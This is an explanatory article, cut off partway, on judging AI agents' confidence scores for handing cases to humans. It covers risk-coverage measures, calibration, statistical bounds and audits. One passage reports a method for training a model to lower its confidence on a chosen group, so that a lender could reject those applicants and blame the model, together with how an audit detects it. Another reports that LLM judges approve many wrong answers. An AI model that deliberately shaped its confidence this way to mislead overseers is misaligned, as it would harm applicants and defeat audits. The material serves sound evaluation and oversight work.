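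AURC breaks the rules on improvement and on swaps because selective risk divides by the number of accepted cases. If the most confident case is an error, it counts as 1 when the system accepts one case, 1/2 when it accepts two, and 1/3 when it accepts three. Generalized risk divides by all n cases, so the same error always counts as 1/n. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the AURC weights for large samples. An error with higher confidence than a share G of all cases has −ln(1 − G) times the average weight across all positions. That is 0.7 times at the median, 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th, with no upper limit. In AUGRC the corresponding weight is 2G, which never exceeds 2.

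Traub and colleagues also object in principle to averaging selective risk, which is the chance of an error given that the system has already accepted the case. Selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose scan the system has just accepted. Someone judging the whole system before any case arrives also has to count the cases it will reject, which generalized risk includes.

Two rankings of ten cases illustrate the objection. Agent A makes two errors, in first and tenth place. Agent B makes three, in fourth, fifth and sixth place.

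| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Errors in top 3 | Errors in top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 | 0 | 3 |

B is less accurate than A and ranks its answers worse, yet it has the better AURC, because A's single error in first place adds more to the AURC than all three of B's errors.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One classifier used a confidence score learned during training. The other ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how uncertain the averaged prediction was. The first classifier had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC but a worse AURC, largely because of a few of its 446 errors. Its four most confident errors all ranked in the top 27% of cases by confidence. The researchers found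 that both classifiers' most confident errors were on images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. A measure that gives such cases seven times the normal weight can end up measuring label quality. Most of JEV's confident "errors" also had unreliable labels, which suggests that language-model evaluations have the same weakness.

The researchers ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, first by AURC and then by AUGRC, to see how often the choice of measure matters. The top three changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the learned score rose from eighth place to third. The rankings under each measure were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the changes. This evidence comes only from image classifiers, not from agents.

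AUGRC has since come into use alongside AURC, and Li reports both. Kuboyama chooses between models by AUGRC and shows that this requires more labelled data than choosing by accuracy. Two models that give identical answers always have the same accuracy, but their AUGRC can differ if one of them is more confident in the wrong answers. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the cases on which the models disagreed settled every comparison of accuracy but none of AUGRC, which took labels for more than half of the cases on average.

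### When the extra weight is justified

For a shop that lets its agent handle only the safest three orders in ten, agent B is the better choice, because it makes no errors on those orders while A gets one in three wrong. AURC correctly ranks B higher for this shop, while AUGRC ranks A higher. If the shop accepts six orders in ten, A is better, with a selective risk of 17% against B's 50%. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods, before anyone has fixed a threshold. Many handoff gates do have a fixed threshold, and when errors are serious, the operator sets it to accept only the most confident cases. No human will catch a confident error there, so the heavy weight AURC gives to such errors is closer to the operator's real losses, provided the labels are right.

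The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages over all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of uncertainty scores that tracked missed cases in critical classes, points out that a method can lead at coverages of 50–70%, lose at 80%, and still have the best AURC, as happened in one of its experiments. More direct measures are the selective risk at the coverage the operator will use and the highest coverage that keeps risk within the operator's limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports the second alongside AURC. Gogulapati also notes that a ranking measure doesn't show where to set the threshold.

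An evaluator who knows only the rough range of coverage can take the area over that range, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this purpose. The choice of range can affect the result, so an area is hard to interpret unless its range is stated. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) re-examined a claim that one reliability signal for language-model reasoning beats all the alternatives that take little compute, using AURC over the full curve and again over coverages up to 73.7%. On a set of maths problems, the claim held for one model over both ranges, but for another model only over the shorter one.

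All four measures, in their usual form, also treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same positions in their confidence rankings have the same AURC and excess AURC, whatever those errors cost. One could be most confident in a wrong $500 refund and the other in a wrong $20 refund. Even if confidence equals the true chance of being right, ranking by it can put cases in the wrong order for a shop. An answer with a 98% chance of being right and $500 at stake has an expected loss of $10, while one with a 90% chance and $20 at stake has an expected loss of $2, yet ranking by confidence accepts the first answer before the second. The shop can instead rank cases by expected loss, and plot the dollars lost on accepted cases rather than the errors.

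### Why a good curve doesn't make 0.98 mean 98%

Risk-coverage curves and all four summary measures depend only on the order of the scores. If a developer squares every confidence score, the curve stays the same. But a shop that computed a threshold of 0.98 from its costs will now hand a human every case that used to score between 0.98 and 0.99.

The confidence values also matter to people who read them. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, and accepting it may help keep the selective risk low, but a doctor who knew about the 30% might choose a different care plan. Fisch and colleagues propose a separate requirement, selective calibration, under which confidence must match the observed frequency among the accepted cases.

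Li's model falls slightly short of that among its most confident answers. The top bin of its reliability diagram holds 966 answers with a mean confidence of 98.4%, and 97.4% of them are right. If each error costs $500 and each check costs $10, the stated confidence implies that accepting all 966 answers would lose about $7,700, less than the $9,660 it would cost to check them. But the bin contains 25 errors, which would cost $12,500.

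## Why can the better-calibrated model be worse at deciding handoffs?

Suppose three models each handle 1,000 refund requests and get 900 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Model B gives 0.99 to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 0.80 to the other 200, of which 108 are right. Model C splits the requests into the same two groups as B but gives them 0.999 and 0.985. A wrong refund costs $500 and a review costs $10, so the cost rule puts the threshold at 0.98.

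| Model | ECE | Errors accepted at 80% coverage | Errors accepted at a threshold of 0.98 | Total cost at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | about 80 | 0 | $10,000 |
| B | 0.052 | 8 | 8 | $6,000 |
| C | 0.096 | 8 | 100 | $50,000 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help staff choose which answers to check. If staff can review only 200 cases, they have to pick them at random, and about 80 errors get through. At a threshold of 0.98, they have to review everything.

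Model B is overconfident by 0.26 on its weaker group, which gives an ECE of 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052. But that group contains 92 of the model's 100 errors, so reviewing those 200 cases leaves only 8 errors. The overconfidence doesn't change which cases are reviewed, because the group's confidence of 0.80 and its true accuracy of 0.54 are both below the 0.98 threshold. An evaluator who chose by ECE would pick A and pay $4,000 more.

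An evaluator choosing by risk-coverage curve would see no difference between B and C. They rank the cases identically, so they have the same AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC (0.90). But at the preset threshold, C accepts every case, including a group in which 46% of the answers are wrong.

ECE does rank C last, but the size of a model's ECE doesn't show whether a given threshold is safe. A model that reported 0.99 and 0.06 for the two groups would also have an ECE of 0.096, but it would cost only $6,000 because it is underconfident only on cases that a human should see anyway.

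With enough labelled cases, the shop can fix C by recalibrating it. After recalibration, B and C would each have scores of 0.99 and 0.54, with an ECE of 0 and still 8 errors at 80% coverage. Recalibration can't help A, because A's scores are all the same.

Recalibration can turn B into A. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy, so a single bin containing all of B's scores would change them all to 0.90. The ECE would fall from 0.052 to 0, but the errors accepted at 80% coverage would rise from 8 to about 80. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against binning for handoffs because it destroys the order of cases within each bin.

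Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure that would rank these three models correctly. They start from a model that is right half the time. A forecast of 0.75 for every correct answer and 0.25 for every wrong one has an ECE of 0.25, while a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the first forecast makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.9, it hands over every case. ECE is the same at either threshold, so the researchers score the decisions instead. For a threshold t, their measure, called EURO, is

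EURO = [(1 − t) × correct answers accepted + t × wrong answers handed over] / [(1 − t) × all correct answers + t × all wrong answers]

The weights match the shop's costs, because accepting a correct answer saves a $10 review and handing over a wrong one saves $490, a ratio of 0.02 to 0.98. At this threshold, EURO is 0.91 for B, 0.84 for A and 0.16 for C.

### What happens to handoffs when calibration improves

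Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained three image classifiers of different sizes and compared four confidence scores, averaging the results over five random seeds. The first score, the baseline, was the probability of the top class, and the second was that probability after temperature scaling. The third came from self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples while the model learns. The fourth came from an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks.

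Temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three classifiers but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. The ensembles reduced the excess AURC the most, because averaging several networks changes the order of the cases. The same pattern held on two other image sets, CIFAR-10 and a collection of car photographs, where self-adaptive training and the ensembles generally improved both measures.

When a model chooses among more than two options, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Two cases swap places if the temperature at which their confidences are equal lies between 1 and the temperature the developer uses. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps almost never happen because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but this argument is too strong, since one such temperature in that range is enough. Only experiments can show how often swaps happen.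 *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) applied temperature scaling to 523 image classifiers, using 5,000 images to fit the temperature and 45,000 to test it. This improved AUROC for some classifiers, but not necessarily the ones whose ECE improved.

Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a better ranking was possible by training a small second network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is missing usable information. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew substantially during training for single classifiers, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed close to zero for the ensemble.

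Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot also tried Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on two multiple-choice tests. Temperature scaling again lowered the ECE without improving the ranking, and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

Subramani and colleagues studied a task closer to the work of agents. They estimated confidence in tool calls, in which a language model uses another program to do something, and averaged the results over six models. The two best-calibrated estimators had a smoothed calibration error of 0.02 and an average EURO of 0.78 across all thresholds. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but also a higher EURO, 0.88. An evaluator who chose an estimator by its low calibration error would therefore have ended up with worse handoffs.

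### A larger model with a higher ECE

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained decision models of three sizes and tested them on 304,822 questions with a single correct answer. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Size | Accuracy | ECE | Selective risk at 80% coverage | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 0.0027 | 7.5% | 0.0189 |
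| 2 billion | 84.1% | 0.0064 | 6.8% | 0.0175 |
| 4 billion | 86.0% | 0.0100 | 5.3% | 0.0148 |

The largest model has the highest ECE, but Yan and Guo conclude that it is the best of the three for threshold-based handoffs. At 80% coverage, it would let through about 12,900 errors, compared with 18,200 for the smallest. Part of the difference comes from its higher accuracy. Its lower excess AURC suggests that its confidence also ranks errors below correct answers more reliably, although Yan and Guo trained each size only once.

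The results by subject make it less clear that the smallest model is better calibrated than the largest. The largest model has a lower ECE on medical questions (0.0025 against 0.0112), as well as on legal and financial ones. Its ECE is higher only on general questions (0.0291 against 0.0168). The smallest model's overall ECE is so low partly because opposite errors on different subjects cancel out. Yan and Guo found that, after temperature scaling, its mean confidence was 1.4 percentage points too high on general questions, but 1.1 points too low on medical questions and 2.0 points too low on financial ones.

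The study therefore shows that choosing a model by overall ECE can select the worst one for handoffs. It is weaker evidence that better calibration comes with worse ranking, because the largest model was better calibrated on three of the four subjects.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions from several kinds of patient data. When the model was worse calibrated on patients with a condition, rejecting low-confidence predictions for that condition helped less, and sometimes made the remaining predictions worse. The study concludes that calibration drives performance after rejection, but a correlation across conditions can't establish that. Rare or hard-to-detect conditions could easily worsen both calibration and ranking.

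### Do calibration and good handoffs conflict?

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) argues that achieving both a low ECE and good handoffs would be "a contradiction except in trivial cases". Maganti studied software that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina and passes uncertain pixels to a human. In Maganti's account, a low ECE requires errors to be spread evenly across confidence levels, while good handoffs require them to be concentrated where uncertainty is high.

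But a calibrated model's errors can be concentrated in its least confident answers. Calibration requires 1% of answers to be wrong at a confidence of 0.99 and 46% to be wrong at 0.54. After recalibration, Model B meets that requirement exactly, and 92 of its 100 errors are in the least confident fifth of cases. If the error rate were the same at every confidence level, a calibrated model would have to give every answer the same confidence, as Model A does.

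If a model is perfectly calibrated, raising the threshold never raises the selective risk, because the risk among accepted cases is the average of 1 − p and a higher threshold removes the cases with the lowest p. How much the risk falls depends on how widely the confidence values are spread, which forecasters call sharpness. For a calibrated model, the resolution term of the Brier score equals the variance of the confidence values. The variance is 0 for Model A and 0.032 for the recalibrated B, so their Brier scores are 0.090 and 0.058.

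Maganti's experiment doesn't show a conflict either, because it never tested handoffs with better calibration. Temperature scaling was supposed to improve calibration, but on the 20 test photographs the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043 with one method of estimating uncertainty and to 0.039 with the other. (Another passage of the paper reports almost no change for the first method.)

Recalibration also couldn't change the ranking of errors, because Maganti's software ranks pixels by a separate uncertainty score rather than by the recalibrated probability. That score is based on how much the output varies when the software rotates and flips the photograph or switches off parts of the network. Its AUROC stayed at 0.881 with rotations and flips and 0.722 with parts switched off. One of the three handoff rules also used the probability, but Maganti found no improvement with that rule.

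Maganti is right that a confident error can pass any check based on confidence. The paper's example is a thin vessel that the software labels as background with high confidence. Maganti argues that no recalibration can fix this, which is true if the missed vessel has the same score as thousands of correct pixels, since recalibration moves them all together. But recalibration can move a whole group of cases below the threshold. For Model C, recalibrating 0.985 to 0.54 sends 92 previously accepted errors to a human.

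Calibration and ranking can also improve together. On a multiple-choice test, Subramani and colleagues found that a classifier using activations from the models' later layers tied for the lowest calibration error and had the highest EURO. Rabanser and Papernot describe multicalibration, a stricter kind of calibration that rules out many ranking errors by requiring confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. They adapt a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues that links this property to the test with the second network, which can gain a substantial advantage only if the first model is miscalibrated in some subgroup that the second can detect. If the agent that gave 0.95 to damaged and late parcels alike were calibrated separately on each kind of order, it would also rank them correctly.

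### When the order of the scores is enough

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes between learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold. An operator doesn't always need to calibrate the score.

If staff can review 200 cases in every 1,000, the operator can send them the 200 with the lowest confidence. This requires no calibration or labelled cases, although the operator won't know the error rate among the rest without checking some of them. If the aim is to minimise cost or stay below a maximum selective risk, and every error costs the same, a good ranking and a labelled sample are enough. A labelled sample of Model C's answers would show that those with a confidence of 0.985 are often wrong. The shop could then set the threshold at 0.999 and pay $6,000, as it would with Model B.

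That threshold works only for Model C's scores. If the developer replaced C with B and left the threshold at 0.999, every case would go to a human, because B's highest score is 0.99. Recalibrating each model instead would let the shop keep its threshold of 0.98. Allahyar and colleagues similarly describe calibration as giving a confidence value a stable meaning in use. The calibration has to hold for the cases the system meets in use, which may differ from those in the sample.

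Calibration is necessary when the operator calculates the threshold from costs and has no labelled cases to check it against. For example, when Model C's confidence is 0.985 and an error costs $500, the expected loss appears to be $7.50, which is less than the cost of a review, but it is actually $230.

Calibration also matters when costs vary from case to case, because each order then has its own threshold. Model B's overconfidence was harmless at $500 per error, but it can cause losses on cheaper orders. If a wrong refund costs $30, the threshold is about 0.67. The shop would accept the answers at 0.80 and lose an average of $13.80 on each, more than the $10 cost of a review. It would make the same mistake whenever an error costs between about $22 and $50.

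Miscalibration can also mislead a shop that ranks its orders by expected loss. Suppose Model C gives a confidence of 0.999 on an order where a mistake would cost $1,000, and 0.985 on one where it would cost $50. The expected losses appear to be $1.00 and $0.75, so the $50 order looks safer. At the true accuracies of 0.99 and 0.54, the expected losses are $10 and $23, so the $50 order is riskier.

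The shop could use labelled cases to find a separate threshold for every price. To do that, it would have to learn how accurate the answers are at each confidence level, which amounts to recalibrating the model.

Evaluators can check the calibration that a handoff depends on by measuring accepted and rejected cases separately. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this by comparing mean confidence with accuracy in each group, at rejection rates from 5% to 90%. At 80% coverage, Model B's gap is 0 among accepted cases and 0.26 among rejected ones, while Model C's gaps are 0.009 and 0.445. The large gap among C's rejected cases is a warning that a lower threshold would let in many more errors than the scores suggest.

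Calibration checks can also reveal that a company is manipulating its handoffs. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes a way to train a model so that its confidence falls for a chosen group while its answers stay correct. In one experiment, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted home improvement loans. A lender could use such a model to reject or delay these applicants and blame the model's uncertainty. Accuracy figures wouldn't show the manipulation, but a reliability diagram would, because the answers in some bins would be right far more often than their confidence implied. The thesis proposes that an auditor test every bin, using a cryptographic method that keeps the model secret. Models can also become underconfident by accident, so a failed test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation.

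## How much does a low error rate among accepted cases prove?

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on past orders, and all 59 orders that the agent accepts turn out right. The observed selective risk is 0, but the true rate could still be close to 5%. If each accepted case has a probability a of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − a)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of a or more, the shop needs a sample in which that chance is at most some small number d:

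(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d, that is, n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − a).

Setting d = 0.05 gives what is called 95% confidence, which here describes the test, not the agent's scores. At that level, it takes 29 error-free accepted cases to show that the error rate is below 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. If each error costs $500, the shop breaks even at an error rate of 2%, and it takes 149 error-free accepted cases to show that the rate is below that.

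Only accepted cases count towards these numbers. At 40% coverage, the shop has to label about 148 past orders to get 59 accepted ones. If the shop sets the threshold before labelling, it needs to label only the orders above that threshold.

### When the sample contains errors

If e of the n accepted cases are wrong, the upper limit on the true rate is the value b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = d, summed over j from 0 to e.

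The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true rate is b. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = d. Clopper and Pearson published this exact binomial bound in 1934, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to selective risk. Every error in the sample raises the number of accepted cases needed for 95% confidence:

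| Limit on selective risk | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, 300 questions about short videos. At one threshold, the system accepted 63.7% of them with an error rate of 9.4%, or about 18 errors in 191 answers. The exact upper confidence limit on the true error rate is 13.7%, so this sample can't show that the true rate is below 10%.

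Simpler bounds can require more data than necessary or set the upper limit on the error rate too low. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. Even in its one-sided form, it needs 600 error-free cases to establish a 5% limit, about ten times as many as the exact bound. The usual normal approximation gives an upper limit of 0 whenever the sample contains no errors, however small the sample is. *SIFT* (2026) warns that such an approximation gives no guarantee for a finite sample.

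The exact bound doesn't require calibrated scores or a good ranking. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sorts labelled cases into three categories: rejected, accepted and right, and accepted and wrong. Given the number accepted, the number wrong follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the selective risk. This holds if the operator chose the threshold without looking at the cases' labels and the cases are independent, which ten claims from one fraudster are not.

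### Choosing a threshold on the same data

Operators usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases at every level of confidence, so no threshold can lower its error rate. The shop tries three thresholds, which accept 59, 93 and 124 labelled cases, and keeps any that meets the 5% row of the table. Each threshold has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is about 9%, and it rises with more thresholds. For the same reason, Li's 427 error-free answers would put the true error rate below 0.7% only if Li had fixed that cutoff before seeing where the first error fell.

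The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing d by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.0025 instead of 0.05, so the minimum number of error-free cases needed to support a 5% error limit rises from 59 to 117. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the number of tests with a binary search, which tries only about log₂ m thresholds on m labelled cases. With roughly 5,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. On separate test photographs, coverage was 85% and the error rate was 1.5%.

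*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid dividing d. In fixed-sequence testing, the operator orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full d, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most d. This holds even if selective risk rises and falls along the sequence.

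The strictest thresholds accept few cases, however, and 20 accepted cases are too few to show that the error rate is below 5%, even if none are errors. A sequence of tests that starts at such a threshold stops immediately. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) instead uses separate training data to choose a starting threshold expected to accept enough cases. Balaji tested this on maths answers from seven small open models, with only 67–158 labelled problems per model. The aim was to show, with 90% confidence, an error rate a quarter below each model's usual rate. The Bonferroni method approved a threshold in 10% of trials and the new method in 28%. Average coverage, counting trials with no approved threshold as zero, rose from 5% to 16%.

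A procedure with a valid 90% guarantee can still be wrong most of the times it approves a threshold, because the guarantee applies across all the samples the operator might have drawn, including those in which no threshold passes. In one of Balaji's simulations, the Bonferroni method approved a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds had a true error rate above the limit. The overall failure rate was still about 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. In most of the failures, the true error rate was only slightly too high, typically exceeding the limit by 4–12% of the limit's value. Operators can simulate the procedure before paying for labels to see how often it is likely to approve a threshold.

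A model's accuracy restricts how low its selective risk can go, so a limit can be checked for feasibility. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share of cases that must be handed off as (m − a)/(1 − a), where m is the model's overall error rate and a is the limit. If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the limit is 10%, at least 15.6% of cases must be handed off. Across 716 combinations of models, datasets, scores and limits, 51 passed at strict limits under Hoeffding's inequality and 80 passed under the best alternative bound. Most of the rest failed because the models made too many errors, which no choice of bound can fix.

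### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on the next case, averaged over the possible calibration samples as well as over new cases. For handoffs, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The operator then picks the lowest threshold at which, for it and every higher threshold,

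(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a,

where n is the number of labelled cases, accepted or not. With 999 labelled orders and a limit of 2%, the threshold can let through 19 errors.

The method limits accepted errors as a share of *all* cases, which is the generalized risk behind AUGRC. If the shop's agent accepts 400 of the 999 orders and gets 19 of those wrong, the generalized risk is 1.9% but the selective risk is 4.75%. The difference was much larger in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems within a fixed token budget and used conformal risk control to decide which answers to submit. On a set of hard problems, the system submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of them, within the 6.5% limit. But it submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems, so roughly 26% of its submitted answers were wrong.

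Conformal risk control doesn't directly apply to selective risk, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. In the earlier example of ten orders with the error in fifth place, raising the threshold to accept only the top five instead of all ten increases selective risk from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise with the threshold, the expected loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to selective risk, but its guarantee still averages over calibration samples. Its experiments don't establish a practical advantage over *Learn then Test*, whose guarantee applies to the threshold actually in use.

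| Method | What it limits | Kind of guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | Selective risk at one threshold | Fails in at most a share d of samples | Independent cases, threshold fixed in advance |
| Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing | Selective risk at the chosen threshold | Fails in at most a share d of samples | Independent cases, list of thresholds fixed in advance |
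| Conformal risk control | Accepted errors as a share of all cases | Holds on average over samples | Exchangeable cases, loss that never rises with the threshold |

Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence. All of these methods also assume that the labels are correct and that the labelled cases come from the same population as the cases in use, so their guarantees can fail when that population changes.

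### Groups with more accepted errors

A limit on overall selective risk doesn't guarantee a low error rate in every group. Suppose a refund agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 accepted orders, a rate of 2%. If 50 of those are gift card orders and they account for 10 of the errors, the error rate is 20% for gift card orders and about 1% for the rest.

Raising the confidence threshold can widen differences in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers accepted fewer cases. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accepting half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On another, predicting hair colour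 from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

Jones and colleagues trace this to confident errors that come from shortcuts in the data. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid in an X-ray. It may then be confidently wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any handoff, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

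Operators can also set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed moderately. Thresholds set by topic and difficulty, with a Bonferroni correction, produced no violations in 500 trials for two of three models on a set of science questions. But they reduced coverage by 22–37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models still had some excess error within groups, and the other handed over every question.

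A guarantee for a specific group needs far more data than an overall one. If gift cards make up 5% of orders and the agent accepts 40% of gift card orders, a random sample needs about 2,950 labelled orders to contain 59 accepted gift card orders. Sampling gift card orders separately reduces that to about 148, but every additional group needs its own sample, and a guarantee that holds for all the groups at once needs larger samples.

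### Rare, costly errors

A severity-weighted version of selective risk adds up what the errors cost instead of counting them. If Lᵢ is the cost of an error in case i, and eᵢ is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

severity-weighted selective risk = (sum of Lᵢeᵢ over accepted cases) / (number of accepted cases).

Suppose one agent accepts 200 orders and makes four $20 errors. Its selective risk is 2%, and it loses $80, or $0.40 per accepted order. Another agent accepts 200 orders and makes two errors, one costing $20 and the other $500. Its selective risk is 1%, yet it loses $2.60 per accepted order.

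Sampling error is also a bigger problem when a few cases carry most of the cost. If only 10 of 200 accepted orders are worth $500 and all ten are right, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for expensive orders is 26%. At that rate, errors on expensive orders would cost about $6.50 per accepted order. The 190 correct decisions on cheap orders are evidence about this risk only if expensive orders are equally easy.

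The solution is to check more of the expensive cases. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) studied AI labels for 121,070 descriptions of US grants worth $126.4 billion in total. One description, "Education", covered $13.9 billion. Human readers checked 651 descriptions, and those that covered more money were more likely to be selected. One rule was designed to keep the share of wrongly labelled dollars to at most 5%. It accepted labels for 80% of the unchecked dollars, and the measured error in held-out tests was 0.6%. A similar rule that counted descriptions instead of dollars accepted none, because the sample was designed to measure dollars. Koomullil tested the dollar rule but did not prove that its limit would hold in use.

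### Calibration among accepted cases

If only the accepted cases are miscalibrated, the overall ECE understates their miscalibration because it averages over all cases, as it did with the gift cards. The average gap among accepted cases is then the ECE divided by the coverage, so at 20% coverage an ECE of 0.01 means a gap of 0.05. If the agent is overconfident and each error costs $500, the shop loses on average $25 more per accepted order than the scores imply.

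Fisch and colleagues call this gap the selective calibration error and train a separate selector to reduce it. The selector rejects cases where the model's confidence value is likely to be wrong, so it may accept a case with a 70% chance of being right if the model reports 0.7. On image and lung cancer tasks, it reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18–25% compared with selecting by confidence. This helps a doctor who reads the probabilities, but a shop that wants few errors among its accepted refunds still needs a threshold on the probability of being right.

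### Errors that no human sees

Once the agent is in use, staff see only the cases it hands over. At a threshold of 0.98, reviewers would find errors in 46% of the answers handed over by Model B from the last section, although only 1% of its accepted answers are wrong. Model C would hand over nothing, so reviewers would see no errors even though 10% of its refunds were wrong. Complaints reveal only some of the errors in accepted cases, since customers rarely report a refund they shouldn't have received.

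To measure selective risk while the agent is in use, the shop has to send a random share of accepted cases to a human. The required sample sizes are the same as before. If the agent accepts 1,000 orders a week and staff audit 5% of them, 299 audits take six weeks and cost $2,990. If none contains an error, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted orders is below 1%, as long as neither the agent nor the mix of orders changed during those weeks.

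Audits can sample some cases at higher rates than others. The shop could check half of the expensive orders and 5% of the cheap ones, then weight each error it finds by one over the order's probability of being audited. An error on an expensive order would count as 2, and one on a cheap order as 20. Koomullil tested a design that concentrated checks where a label covered a lot of money and was likely to be wrong. With 100 human labels, it reduced the typical error in the estimated total by 42% compared with sampling by dollar value alone, though the gain almost vanished under one setting of the prediction model. Every case needs a minimum chance of being audited. Without that minimum, Koomullil's intervals missed the true total too often, because a confident error with almost no chance of being checked could go undetected.

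Auditing only the cases that already look suspicious can miss most of the bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited AI labels for LinkedIn records and estimated that about 91% of the resulting bias (90% interval 57–99%) came from records the AI had wrongly left unflagged. Adding a location rule to the labelling reduced that share to about half, so which records are best to audit depends on the system.

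A second AI model is cheaper than a human auditor but may miss many of the same errors. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) found that a language model judging each answer once approved 38–94% of the wrong ones. If 20 accepted refunds were wrong, a judge like that would catch about 1 to 12 of them.

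## Does a threshold still work when the cases change?

The guarantees in the last section assume that the labelled cases and the cases in use come from the same population. That assumption often fails, and researchers call the resulting difference distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when customers start sending different photos. In label shift, how common each outcome is changes, as when fraud becomes more common. In concept shift, what counts as correct changes, as when managers rewrite the returns policy.

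### One refund agent, three changes

Suppose the refund agent recommends a refund on each of 1,000 claims, so it is right whenever the claim is genuine. Of the 800 claims with clear photos, 792 are genuine, and the agent gives them all a confidence of 0.99. Of the 200 with blurry photos, 108 are genuine, and the agent gives them 0.54. (These are Model B's numbers after recalibration.) With a threshold of 0.98, the agent accepts the claims with clear photos. As before, a wrong refund costs $500 and a review costs $10. The shop keeps the threshold and then meets one of three changes:

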